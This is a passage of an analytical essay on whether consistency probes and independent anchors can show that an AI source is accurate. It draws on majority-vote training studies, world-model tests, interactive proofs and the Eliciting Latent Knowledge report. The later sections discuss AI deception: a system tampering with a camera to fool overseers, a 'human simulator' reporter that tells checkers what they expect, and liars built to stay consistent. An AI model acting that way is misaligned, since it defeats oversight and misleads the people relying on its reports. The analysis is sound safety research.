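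Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, but training on true answers raised it to 62.7%. That comparison overstates the disadvantage of voting, because the researchers tested the models on the same problems they had trained them on, so the model trained on true answers could have memorised them. The voting result is still a reason for a checker to be cautious. If nearly all of a model's attempts at each problem agree, but only 22% of its answers are right, most of the answers it repeats are false.

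### Why wrong labels can do little harm

The two-answer example treats each problem as if it were trained separately. In practice, a model uses the same parameters for every problem, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this sharing protects the model from many wrong majorities.

Each update combines the changes from all the problems in a batch, so how far wrong majorities pull it off course depends mostly on whether their errors have something in common. Suppose that 64 of 100 problems have correct majorities, and each pushes the model one unit in a shared direction, towards better reasoning. The other 36 have wrong majorities, and each pushes one unit at right angles to that direction. If these 36 pushes are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their combined length is only about √36, or 6. The update is then about 5 degrees off course. If all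 36 push the same way, their combined length is 36 and the update is about 29 degrees off.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards. They measured the cosine of the angle between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. When they reversed about 20% of the rewards at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a single rule based on solution length, it fell to 0.29. For majority voting, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

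They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-4B-Base, by majority vote. In the first batch of 256 problems, they measured the effect of a wrong majority on 76. They estimate that the first update made correct solutions more likely on 82% of these. They also looked at 66 hard problems outside the training set on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 updates, 13 of these had a correct majority, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. So training by majority vote can correct an error that the model previously made most of the time, which can't happen in the two-answer example.

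In the same experiment, the average reward in majority-vote training was a consistency score, the share of attempts that matched the most common answer. At the start, this score exceeded the model's accuracy by 9 percentage points. The gap grew to 15 points during training by vote but stayed at 9 or 10 during training on true answers. Even in this favourable case, a checker who used consistency to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by more as training by vote went on.

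Training on majority votes also improved the model's single answers more than its majority answers. After 20 updates, accuracy on single answers had risen by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem had risen only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. The model had largely learned to give immediately the answer it would previously have reached by voting. For a checker, this has much the same effect as a developer building voting into the product.

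### When the protection fails

Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worse on widely shared misconceptions and when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. The second condition fits two of the failures. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model that Yang and colleagues trained must have trained on each one many times. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 problems in batches of 64, so their model had gone through the whole set about 31 times when it collapsed after 500 updates.

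But repetition can't explain why accuracy fell on Shafayat and colleagues' largest set, which contained 17,398 problems. At 16 problems per update, the model needed nearly 1,100 updates to see them all once, and accuracy began to fall well before that. Perhaps 16 problems are too few for the errors to cancel, since Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared direction dominates only beyond a few dozen. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and settings. Wilson and colleagues also trained only one model, for a short time, and its errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

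The model's starting ability matters too. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting improved only models specialised in mathematics, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse at mathematics. Liao and colleagues report that voting raised the same model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 43.9% to 61.6%, but they trained and tested it on the same problems. Rahman and colleagues got voting to work for an untuned version of the Llama model by first training it on worked solutions showing the full reasoning. Training it on the final solutions alone didn't help.

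### Labels that fit together

Majority voting compares several answers to one question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues instead looked for consistency across many questions (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). They gave a model a collection of claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, searched for the set of true and false labels that fitted together best, and then trained the model on those labels.

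A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each one from all the others. The researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the labels and subtract a penalty for contradictions. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5. At 0.6, the sum is about −51, which is worse. Labelling every claim "true" would make each label easy to predict, so the penalty applies when two different answers to the same question are both labelled true.

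The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from bad initial labels.

Models trained on the resulting labels matched models trained on correct ones, both on GSM8K and on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right about 80% of the time. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, even though their labels were perfectly consistent.

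Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method should fail. They imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned connected good poetry with the sun. Like contrast-consistent search, the method finds a pattern that is already prominent in the model. That pattern was evidently close to the truth on TruthfulQA, but the method could find a common mistake instead on a subject where most of the training text repeats it.

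*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why such methods can work. A few correct labels usually fit many different rules, so a developer needs a way to choose among them. The paper proposes choosing the rule that is most coherent according to the pretrained model, and argues that this model gives the best worst-case guarantee in practice because it was trained on the largest available sample of data. On this account, coherence helps because the model already contains information about the world. Schlick made a similar argument about the statements of science.

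### What to ask about a source's training

The engineer should find out whether her source's developer rewarded agreement, and what kind, before she counts the source's agreement about the clay liner as evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys training methods that reward a model for its own certainty or for agreement among its answers. Either kind of reward could make a source repeat itself more without making it more accurate. If the developer rewarded repeated answers, the engineer should give them little weight and use other kinds of probes. Those probes may stay informative for longer, since greater consistency on one rule didn't reliably carry over to others in Paleka and colleagues' adjusted forecasts.

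She should also ask what outside evidence the training used. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, before accuracy falls. Liao and colleagues had a program check the calculations in each solution and gave more votes to the solutions that passed, which raised a small mathematics model's accuracy on one competition set from 15.8% to 20.8%. Neither safeguard would reassure her much if it covered only mathematics, because nobody would have checked whether the source's errors about clay and solvents have a common cause.

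The most useful figures would be the pass rates of right and wrong answers, before and after the training, on questions like hers with known answers. If a developer reports only that the source has become more consistent, either column of accuracies in the two-answer example could be the true one. If developers learn which probes checkers rely on, they can reward good performance on those too, which is the danger Sutradhar and Roger saw in optimising a measure of belief.

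## Whether very many questions can restore the test

A checker can try to compensate for weaker probes by using more of them. A source that contradicts itself once in a hundred answers will usually get through ten probes without a contradiction, but has only a 5% chance of getting through three hundred. Defenders of consistency tests can therefore accept premise 2 for any short test and argue that a long enough test would still separate false accounts from true ones. Their main reason is that facts are connected, so further questions force a source to defend a falsehood in more places.

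### Lies that need more lies

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, imagined falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from the beach at Half Moon Bay. The geologist might see at once that it was the wrong kind of rock, or too rough to have spent years in the surf. Yudkowsky didn't know enough about pebbles to guess what would give him away. He used the example to argue that a liar has to falsify every fact noticeably linked to the lie, even when he doesn't know the link exists.

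In another of his examples, a man claims to have been on a business trip. Asked what it was about, he invents confidential negotiations with a major client. When the listener offers to call the man's boss and thank him for including the man, the man has to add that his boss is out of the office.

The checker has an advantage in such an exchange because one inconsistent answer is enough to expose a lie. Questioning can expose an honest mistake in the same way if the source knows facts that conflict with it, as the length of Saturn's year conflicts with a cube law of gravity.

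Yudkowsky limited his claim to liars who aren't gods, and he accepted that many lies are never discovered and that some links between facts are too weak to use. For example, a penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but no astronomer could tell by observing the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails.

Another limit is that a checker can easily assume a link between facts that doesn't exist in a subject she doesn't know well. Yudkowsky did this in a later essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, when he imagined passing off a driveway pebble as one from a beach. A geologist among his readers pointed out that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert couldn't tell the difference.

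A more serious objection is that the geologist, who is holding the pebble, and the boss, who knows whether there was a trip, both have evidence that the liar doesn't control. An engineer who only questions her source can compare its answers with one another, but a source that works out the consequences of its false account can give a matching answer each time. A more capable source is closer to the god that Yudkowsky excluded. One reader of his essay gave the example of an AI that lies about having adopted a destructive goal, and saw no way to expose the lie until the AI began pursuing the goal.

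### Why most beliefs might have to be true

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more general reason for optimism in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). He held that most of the beliefs in a coherent set must be true.

Davidson's argument starts from how someone could learn a stranger's language. The interpreter notices that the stranger says a certain sentence when it rains and rarely otherwise, so she takes it to mean that it is raining. If she supposed instead that the stranger was usually wrong about the weather, she would have no reason to think the sentence was about weather. In the simplest cases, then, what a belief is about depends on what normally causes it. Davidson concluded that nobody's beliefs could be largely false, which would rule out Schlick's fairy tale as anyone's complete system of belief.

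If Davidson is right, every false belief has many true ones around it, and a long enough series of questions might bring it into conflict with them. But he accepted that any particular belief can be false. His conclusion allows for a source that is wrong 5% of the time, and those errors are what worry the engineer. True beliefs also conflict with a false one only if they are connected to it. In the counting example with ten independent facts, for any given error, one of the consistent worlds contained only that error.

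His argument is also about beliefs, so it offers no assurance about a liar's statements. It may not cover language models at all, since what they write about clay comes mostly from texts about clay, not from contact with it.

### Narrowing the list of candidates

Burns makes a related argument about a model's activations. Burns and colleagues devised a search that used only the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, but many irrelevant features satisfy that rule. Burns expects that a highly capable model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as what the model itself takes to be true and what a human would say. A search could list these candidates, and a little more information would then identify the right one. Each yes/no piece of information can halve the list, so three are enough for eight candidates and ten for 1,024.

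Burns suggests separating the model's view from the human one by using questions that no human can answer. On those questions, a feature that tracks human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while one that tracks the model's own view should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

A reader replied that the list of candidates could be astronomically long. Suppose a model stores each of 100 unrelated facts along its own axis, with a true statement at +1 or −1 and its negation at the opposite value. Giving each axis a weight of +1 or −1 and adding up the results produces a feature. Every choice of weights puts each statement on the opposite side from its negation, so 2¹⁰⁰ features, or about 10³⁰, satisfy the rule. The reader thought this arrangement unlikely, but expected real models to store facts in groups, such as those accepted by one political party and not another. Twenty such groups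 would still allow about a million combinations. More rules would remove some of these, but only where the facts are logically connected.

Even with a short list, the last step identifies whose view a feature represents, not whether that view is correct. This could expose a lying source, because the truth would be on the list. But a source that is mistaken about clay would be just as confident of its mistake on questions no human can answer, and the true answer might not be on the list.

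### What a clean record is worth

The value of more questions depends on two rates. Let *e* be the chance that a false account slips on any one probe, and *d* the chance that a true account does. The second rate isn't zero, since true answers sometimes fail a test too. If the probes are conditionally independent, a true account gets through n of them without a slip with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, and a false one with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is therefore

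((1 − d) / (1 − e))ⁿ ≈ exp(n(e − d))

The approximation holds when both rates are small, because the logarithm of 1 − x is then close to −x.

Suppose a true account slips on 0.1% of probes and a false one on 1%. A clean record over 300 probes is then about 15 times as likely if the account is true as if it is false. For a source that is right 95% of the time, this likelihood ratio would cut the chance of error from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 290. But if the false account slips on only 0.15% of probes, the ratio is about 1.16, and the chance of error falls only to about 1 in 23. Reaching a ratio of 20 would then take about 6,000 clean probes.

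Those 6,000 probes have a further problem. A true account that slips once in a thousand answers has only a 0.25% chance of getting through all of them cleanly, so the checker will almost never see the clean record she needs. She has to count slips instead. If an account slips k times in n probes, the ratio becomes

(d / e)ᵏ × ((1 − d) / (1 − e))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a true account slips on 0.1% of probes and a false one on 0.15%, each slip reduces the likelihood ratio in favor of truth by about a third. A true account slips six times in 6,000 probes on average, which leaves a ratio of about 1.8.

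| Slip rate of the false account (true account: 0.1%) | 1% | 0.15% | 0.125% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 300 clean probes | 15 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Clean probes needed for a ratio of 20 | 331 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance that a true account gets through them cleanly | 72% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| Probes needed if a true account slips at its usual rate | 445 | 32,000 | 111,000 |

The last row is the most realistic guide to the work involved. Halving the gap between the two rates, from 0.05 to 0.025 percentage points, multiplies the required number of probes by about 3.5. Each further halving multiplies the number by about four.

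When the gap is zero, the ratio stays at 1 however many questions the checker asks. The gap can also be negative, because a liar with a simple prepared story may slip less often than an honest source describing messy facts. If the liar slips on 0.05% of probes and the honest source on 0.1%, then 300 probes without a slip give a ratio of 0.86, which is slight evidence against the account.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

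The formula can greatly overstate the evidence a clean record provides, because it assumes that every false account slips at the same rate. Suppose instead that a tenth of the source's false accounts are as consistent as its true ones and the rest slip on 1% of probes. After 300 clean probes, the ratio is about 6.3, compared with 15 under the formula. After 3,000, it is almost 10, compared with more than 600 billion. By then nearly all the surviving false accounts come from the consistent tenth, which more probes can't distinguish from true accounts, so the ratio can never exceed 10.

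If a share q of false accounts are no more likely to show an inconsistency than true ones, a clean record can be at most 1/q times as likely from a true account as from a false one, however many questions are asked. For a small model that repeats a quarter of its wrong answers every time, this ceiling is 4 on a resampling test. For a larger model that makes fewer errors but repeats two thirds of them, it is 1.5. The ceiling falls as models grow if self-consistent errors hold steady while inconsistent ones disappear, as Tan and colleagues found on science and trivia questions.

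The formula also fails when probes repeat one another. If the engineer's 300 probes are 15 questions in twenty wordings each, and the source treats every wording alike, she effectively has only 15 probes. With slip rates of 0.1% and 1%, a clean record then favors the lower rate by a factor of about 1.15. She needs questions that require the source to work out something new.

A source can also stay consistent more easily when it can see its earlier answers. Suppose it has blamed traces of solvent in a monitoring well on an older spill that never happened, and the engineer asks for the year of the spill. Within one conversation, it can read the year it gave before and repeat it. In separate sessions, it can't do this unless the product carries notes from one session to the next. If it picks at random from twenty plausible years each time, two sessions will agree only 5% of the time.

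Finally, a slip counts only if the checker notices it. If she notices one in five, the effective rates of 0.1% and 1% fall to 0.02% and 0.2%, and the ratio for 300 probes without a *detected* slip is about 1.7 instead of 15. The engineer would notice that two dates conflict, but she might miss that a claimed acidity is incompatible with a mineral mentioned forty answers earlier. A capable source's remaining slips are likely to be subtle ones, so the proportion she notices may fall along with the slip rate. She could compensate by flagging anything that looks odd, but she would then flag more true accounts.

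### Asking where the falsehood matters

Choosing better questions may help more than asking more of them. Suppose that only one probe in a hundred bears on the falsehood, and that the false account leads to inconsistent answers on an extra 5% of those. Across all probes, the gap is 1% of 5%, or 0.05 percentage points, which is the case that required 6,000 clean probes. If every probe bears on the falsehood, the gap is 5 percentage points, and about 58 clean probes give the same ratio.

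Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a case where unusual probes exposed errors that ordinary ones missed. They trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was given as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, without a map. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets.

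When asked for routes between pairs of places that hadn't appeared together in training, the networks gave a valid route at least 96% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which it could still reach the destination, and let it continue.

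| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A navigator with the true map would complete every route. Success on one journey with 10% detours therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 / 0.08, or 12.5, in favor of the true map over the network trained on shortest routes. Success on an ordinary journey has a ratio of only 1 / 0.99, or 1.01. The checker would need about 250 ordinary successes in a row to learn as much as from one success with detours.

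The network trained on random walks shows the risk of relying on a single kind of unusual question. It coped with detours very well until they became extremely frequent, but the map implied by its routes was physically impossible, with streets labelled north-west that ran east and others that would need flyovers. Vafa and colleagues drew this map with a program that added false streets only when a route couldn't fit the real ones. When they introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, the program drew a map much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just occasional errors in following a correct map.

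Another probe did expose it. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward journeys. The network trained on random walks passed this test only half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes only 10% of the time. This is a true consistency test because the checker only needs to know that the two routes meet, not which turns are legal afterwards. But the researchers needed a real map to find routes that met, and they also used it to grade the detours. A checker without a map would have had trouble designing either test.

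They also described a game in which a huge number of poor questions would reveal almost nothing. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random ignores the position, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Asking it for one move at a time would rarely expose this. A checker would do better to ask for a long sequence of moves that fills a column, then see whether the program tries to add another disc to that column.

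The same team gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4, an early model by current standards, solved every puzzle whose clues settled the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues could be true often differed between the sets, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating them alike. Unusual questions can evidently catch slips from a source whose ordinary answers are all correct. They may therefore raise the slip rate of true accounts as well as false ones, and only the difference between the two rates helps a checker tell them apart.

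### Planets without gravity

In a follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance apart.

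They trained the network further on examples of the force, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses and did not depend on distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

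The five formulas contradict one another, so a checker could have seen that something was wrong without knowing any physics. This supports the argument that asking very many questions can restore the test. But the researchers obtained those answers by retraining the network, which someone who can only converse with a source cannot do. They also ran a small test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without explaining what the values were, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the formulas were simpler than the network's. A model that can use Newton's law correctly elsewhere may still fail to connect it with a list of unlabelled numbers.

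Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit network's failure to its design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. They gave their own network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to its training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit an ellipse to each orbit, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the planet's most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

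The contradictions that exposed the first network therefore came from a fault that better design could remove. The ellipse-fitting network would be harder to expose by questioning, because its account is coherent and is accurate for a planet orbiting a sun with nothing else nearby. The account would presumably be wrong if a passing star pulled the planet off its ellipse, but the checker would have to think to ask about this case and know roughly what should happen.

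### Whether cheap questioning can keep up

Programs can ask questions and compare the answers cheaply. At an assumed one cent per probe, the 32,000 probes in the table would cost $320 and the 111,000 would cost $1,110, both far less than the cost of a leaking landfill. For now, automation could make up for a considerable loss of power per probe.

Adding more probes would compensate less well if the gap kept shrinking. If each new generation of sources halved the gap, the checker would need about four times as many probes as for the previous generation, and the price per probe would have to fall by three quarters just to keep the total cost level. At constant prices, ten halvings would make the test about a million times as expensive.

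Comparing answers in pairs gives more chances to find a contradiction. 300 answers form 44,850 pairs, and 6,000 form about 18 million. Suppose that any two answers from a false account are more likely to contradict each other than two from a true one, but only by one in a million. A program that compared all 18 million pairs would then find about 18 extra contradictions on average. This is probably the strongest form of the reply, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of questions. But the pairs aren't independent, because each answer belongs to thousands of them. If all the answers describe one coherent false world, the program will find no contradictions at all.

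The engineer may also run out of distinct questions long before she runs out of money. A clay liner's thickness, composition, construction history and a few hundred other properties might affect whether the solvent gets through. A program can turn these into 32,000 questions, but many will test the same few beliefs in different words.

She also cannot tell from a clean record which column of the table applies. To find out, she needs anchors on subjects where she already knows the source's account is false.

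## Why some answers must be checked independently

The engineer can use anchors to measure how well a consistency test works, and can also use a single anchor to rule out an account that gets it wrong. This works especially well against a consistent account, because its answers depend on one another and one wrong answer can discredit many more. Computer scientists have worked out exactly how consistency checks and known values combine in some small, fully defined problems.

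### Multiplying by the wrong number

Suppose a program is meant to double numbers modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7. Doubling 5 gives 10, which becomes 3. The program mistakenly triples its inputs instead.

| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output, 2x mod 7 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Program's output, 3x mod 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

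A checker who can add but not multiply could still test the program g with the rule

g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y)

because doubling two numbers and adding the results is the same as adding the numbers and doubling the sum. But tripling also obeys this rule. The program therefore passes on all 49 pairs of inputs, although six of its seven outputs are wrong.

If the checker knows that twice 1 is 2, this one value shows that the program is wrong. Knowing that twice 0 is 0 doesn't help, because an anchor can't distinguish between accounts that agree on it, and every function that obeys the rule gives 0 at 0. (Setting x and y to 0 gives g(0) + g(0) = g(0), so g(0) must be 0.)

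There are 7⁷ = 823,543 ways to assign an output to each of the seven inputs. Only seven of them obey the rule on every pair, namely multiplication by each number from 0 to 6. A checker who knows the correct output for any one input except 0 can tell which of the seven is right. Without the rule, the checker would have to know all seven outputs.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published this test in 1993 for functions with too many inputs to try every pair, so the checker picks pairs at random. Call a function *linear* if it obeys the rule on every pair. Goldreich (2016) proves in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* that if a function differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of its inputs, it breaks the rule on a random pair with a probability of at least δ/2 or 1/6, whichever is smaller. So a function that fails on only 1% of pairs must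 agree with some linear function on at least 98% of inputs.

The theorem doesn't identify *which* linear function. The tripling program matches a linear function perfectly, but it's the wrong one.

A slip in the same program would be much easier to find. Suppose the program triples every input except 2, where it returns 0 instead of 6. It fails on 16 of the 49 pairs. Blum and colleagues also devised a way to repair such slips. To find the value at 2, the checker subtracts g(y) from g(2 + y) for each of the seven possible values of y and takes the most common result. She gets 6 five times, 0 once and 5 once, so she settles on 6, which is what tripling gives, but the correct answer is 4. The repair has removed the only fault that the test could find, and the output is still wrong. A developer who asks a language model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer risks the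 same outcome.

Blum and colleagues combined the linearity rule with a neighbour test, which Warmbrand (2003) describes in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. When the input goes up by 1, the output of a program that multiplies by 2 should go up by 2. The tripling program's output goes up by 3, so it fails this test at every input. The neighbour test alone would accept 2x + 1, which is wrong on all seven inputs, but the linearity rule rejects that function on every pair. Although the neighbour test compares two of the program's own outputs, the checker has to get the correct step of 2 from somewhere else.

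### A chain that ends in a known value

The tripling program isn't designed to avoid detection. The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, works even against an opponent that tries to avoid it. A *prover* with unlimited computing power claims to know the sum of a formula's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. A *verifier* with very little computing power has to decide whether to accept the claimed total. With 50 variables, the sum has more than 10¹⁵ terms, so the verifier can't add them up, but she can work out the formula's value at any single point.

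An example with two variables shows how the protocol works. Take the formula g(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab, with all arithmetic modulo 101. When a and b are each 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the true total is 9. Suppose the prover claims the total is 10.

1. The verifier asks for a formula for the partial total, g(a, 0) + g(a, 1), with a left as a variable. The honest reply would be 7a + 1, which gives 1 at a = 0 and 8 at a = 1, for a total of 9. The prover needs a total of 10, so it sends 8a + 1.
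2. The verifier confirms that 1 + 9 = 10. She then picks a random value for a between 0 and 100, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41 there, although the true partial total is 36.
3. She asks for a formula for g(5, b), with b left as a variable. The honest reply would be 16b + 10. The prover now needs the values at b = 0 and b = 1 to add up to 41, so it sends 21b + 10.
4. She confirms that 10 + 31 = 41 and picks a random value for b, say 7. The prover's formula gives 157, or 56 modulo 101. She calculates g(5, 7) herself, gets 122, or 21 modulo 101, and rejects the claim.

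The earlier checks only compare the prover's statements with one another, and the false claim passes them all. These checks are still necessary because they force the prover to keep making false claims until it makes one the verifier can test by calculating the answer. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round the prover has at most one chance in 101 that the random value is one where its false formula agrees with the true one. Its overall chance of going undetected is therefore at most about 2%, and using a much larger number than 101 makes that chance negligible. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the prover, because it must commit to each formula before it learns the next random value.

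The engineer can imitate some of this by choosing her questions at random and recording each answer before she asks the next one. But she has no formula for the liner that she could evaluate at one point to check the last answer. Ordinary facts are also much more loosely connected. A wrong total in the protocol leads to wrong answers at nearly every later point, whereas a contractor's false record of how he compacted the clay may affect very few other answers.

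She could agree with the source on an exact mathematical model of the liner. She could then, in principle, use a protocol of this kind to check whether the source had calculated the model's prediction correctly, but not whether the model matched the clay in the ground.

### Observations that keep arriving

The philosopher Laurence BonJour proposed something like an anchor for a person's whole set of beliefs. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he argued that coherence is what justifies our beliefs about the world. He therefore had to answer Schlick's objection that a fairy tale can be coherent too.

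BonJour's answer starts from beliefs that we neither choose nor infer. For example, someone who looks at a desk finds herself believing that a red book is on it. BonJour's *observation requirement* is that a system of beliefs can be justified only if it treats a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs as reliable. Such beliefs can then conflict with the rest of the system and force changes to it. BonJour argued that if a system stays coherent over a long period while new observations keep arriving, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world that causes those observations.

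BonJour's observation requirement rules out Schlick's storyteller, who protects his tale by refusing to let any observation count against it. One objection is that beliefs can arise spontaneously without coming from the world, as in a dream, so someone who trusted such beliefs could meet the requirement and still be wrong about nearly everything. BonJour accepted that a deceiver could in theory supply a steady stream of coherent experiences, but he argued that this explanation is less likely from the start than the ordinary one, in which the world causes those experiences.

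That reply is more convincing for eyesight than for an AI source that controls the evidence. If the engineer learns the readings from her monitoring wells only through the source's summaries, she keeps receiving observations, but none of them is an independent check on the source. For that, she has to read the instruments herself or get the readings from someone who doesn't depend on the source.

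### How many anchors are enough

Statistical learning theory gives a standard bound on how many anchors a checker needs when she draws them at random. Suppose there are N possible accounts, and she establishes the true answers to m questions drawn at random from some larger collection. An account that is wrong on more than a share ε of that collection agrees with all m answers with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that at least one such account survives is therefore at most

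N(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ N exp(−εm)

To keep this chance below p, she needs

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/p)) / ε

For the 1,024 consistent worlds from the ten-fact count, an error rate of 5% and a risk of 1%, the bound requires 231 anchors. Doubling the number of accounts adds only about 14. Requiring consistency helps because it keeps N small. If inconsistent accounts were also allowed, the bound would require more anchors than there are questions.

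The ln N term allows for a learner that picks an account after seeing the anchors. If the source chose its account before the engineer drew her anchors, she is testing only one account and needs about 90 anchors, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01.

That result limits the source's overall error rate but doesn't show that any particular answer is correct. If the engineer already expects the source to be right 95% of the time, it could still be wrong about the liner after 90 correct answers. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 4,600 anchors. The mod 7 program needed only one anchor because the linearity rule connected that value to all the others.

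A more serious problem is that the bound assumes the anchors come from the same collection as the questions the checker cares about, but she can draw anchors only from questions she can check. A source like Alice, the character in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment who gave wrong answers only about companies, would agree with any number of anchors on other topics. A checker who knew about Alice's bias would ask about companies, but a source could also be wrong only on questions that no checker can answer.

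### A source that answers as its checker would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case. The report comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on making advanced AI systems trustworthy. In the report, *latent knowledge* means facts that a model uses in its predictions but doesn't reveal.

The main example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the equipment that protects a diamond. The system contains a *predictor*, which forecasts what a camera will show after any given sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose forecast footage looks good to humans. Stopping a thief would produce such footage, but so would tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the thief has taken it. To forecast the footage from a tampered camera correctly, the predictor must in some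 sense represent the tampering.

The obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, so the training has to use those. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well:

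- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the forecast footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

People reach the right conclusion in the training cases, so the two reporters give identical answers. Their answers differ only when the evidence would mislead a person.

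Christiano and colleagues discuss training a reporter, but the same reasoning applies to a checker testing a finished source. A source that reliably predicts her conclusions will agree with her on every anchor. An honest and equally accurate source would do the same, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 however many anchors she uses.

The engineer's own mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose she uses 1,000 anchors and is wrong about ten of them. A perfectly accurate, honest source would score 99%, while one that repeats her beliefs would score 100%. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to reduce such errors. People could mark an answer as wrong only when they are confident, other AI systems could point out how those people might be mistaken, and someone could review examples that seem suspiciously influential. The engineer can at least recheck every anchor where a capable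 source disagrees with her before she counts the disagreement as the source's error.

### Harder anchors and their limits

The report proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible case where the method produces a dishonest reporter.

One of the builder's proposals is to get the answers from somebody who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool other people, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign that anyone used them and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. The engineer could similarly build a small test liner with a hidden defect and ask the source about it.

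The breaker replies that a reporter could imitate a better observer, one who considers all hundred weaknesses. Such a reporter would match every answer that a human operator could supply, but it would still give the wrong answer about tampering that relies on physics unknown to humans. The report's example is a fact about transistors that lets apparently harmless operations corrupt a computer's memory.

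The builder then suggests using AI assistants to extend human knowledge, so that people can answer harder questions. But training a network to predict well may take much less computation than producing explanations people can follow. With a similar amount of computation, the best available human understanding could therefore fall short of what the predictor has learned.

A third proposal is to search for the changes to people's own picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker objects that the best resulting picture may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. Someone who adopted it could forecast the footage very well without being able to tell whether the diamond was still there.

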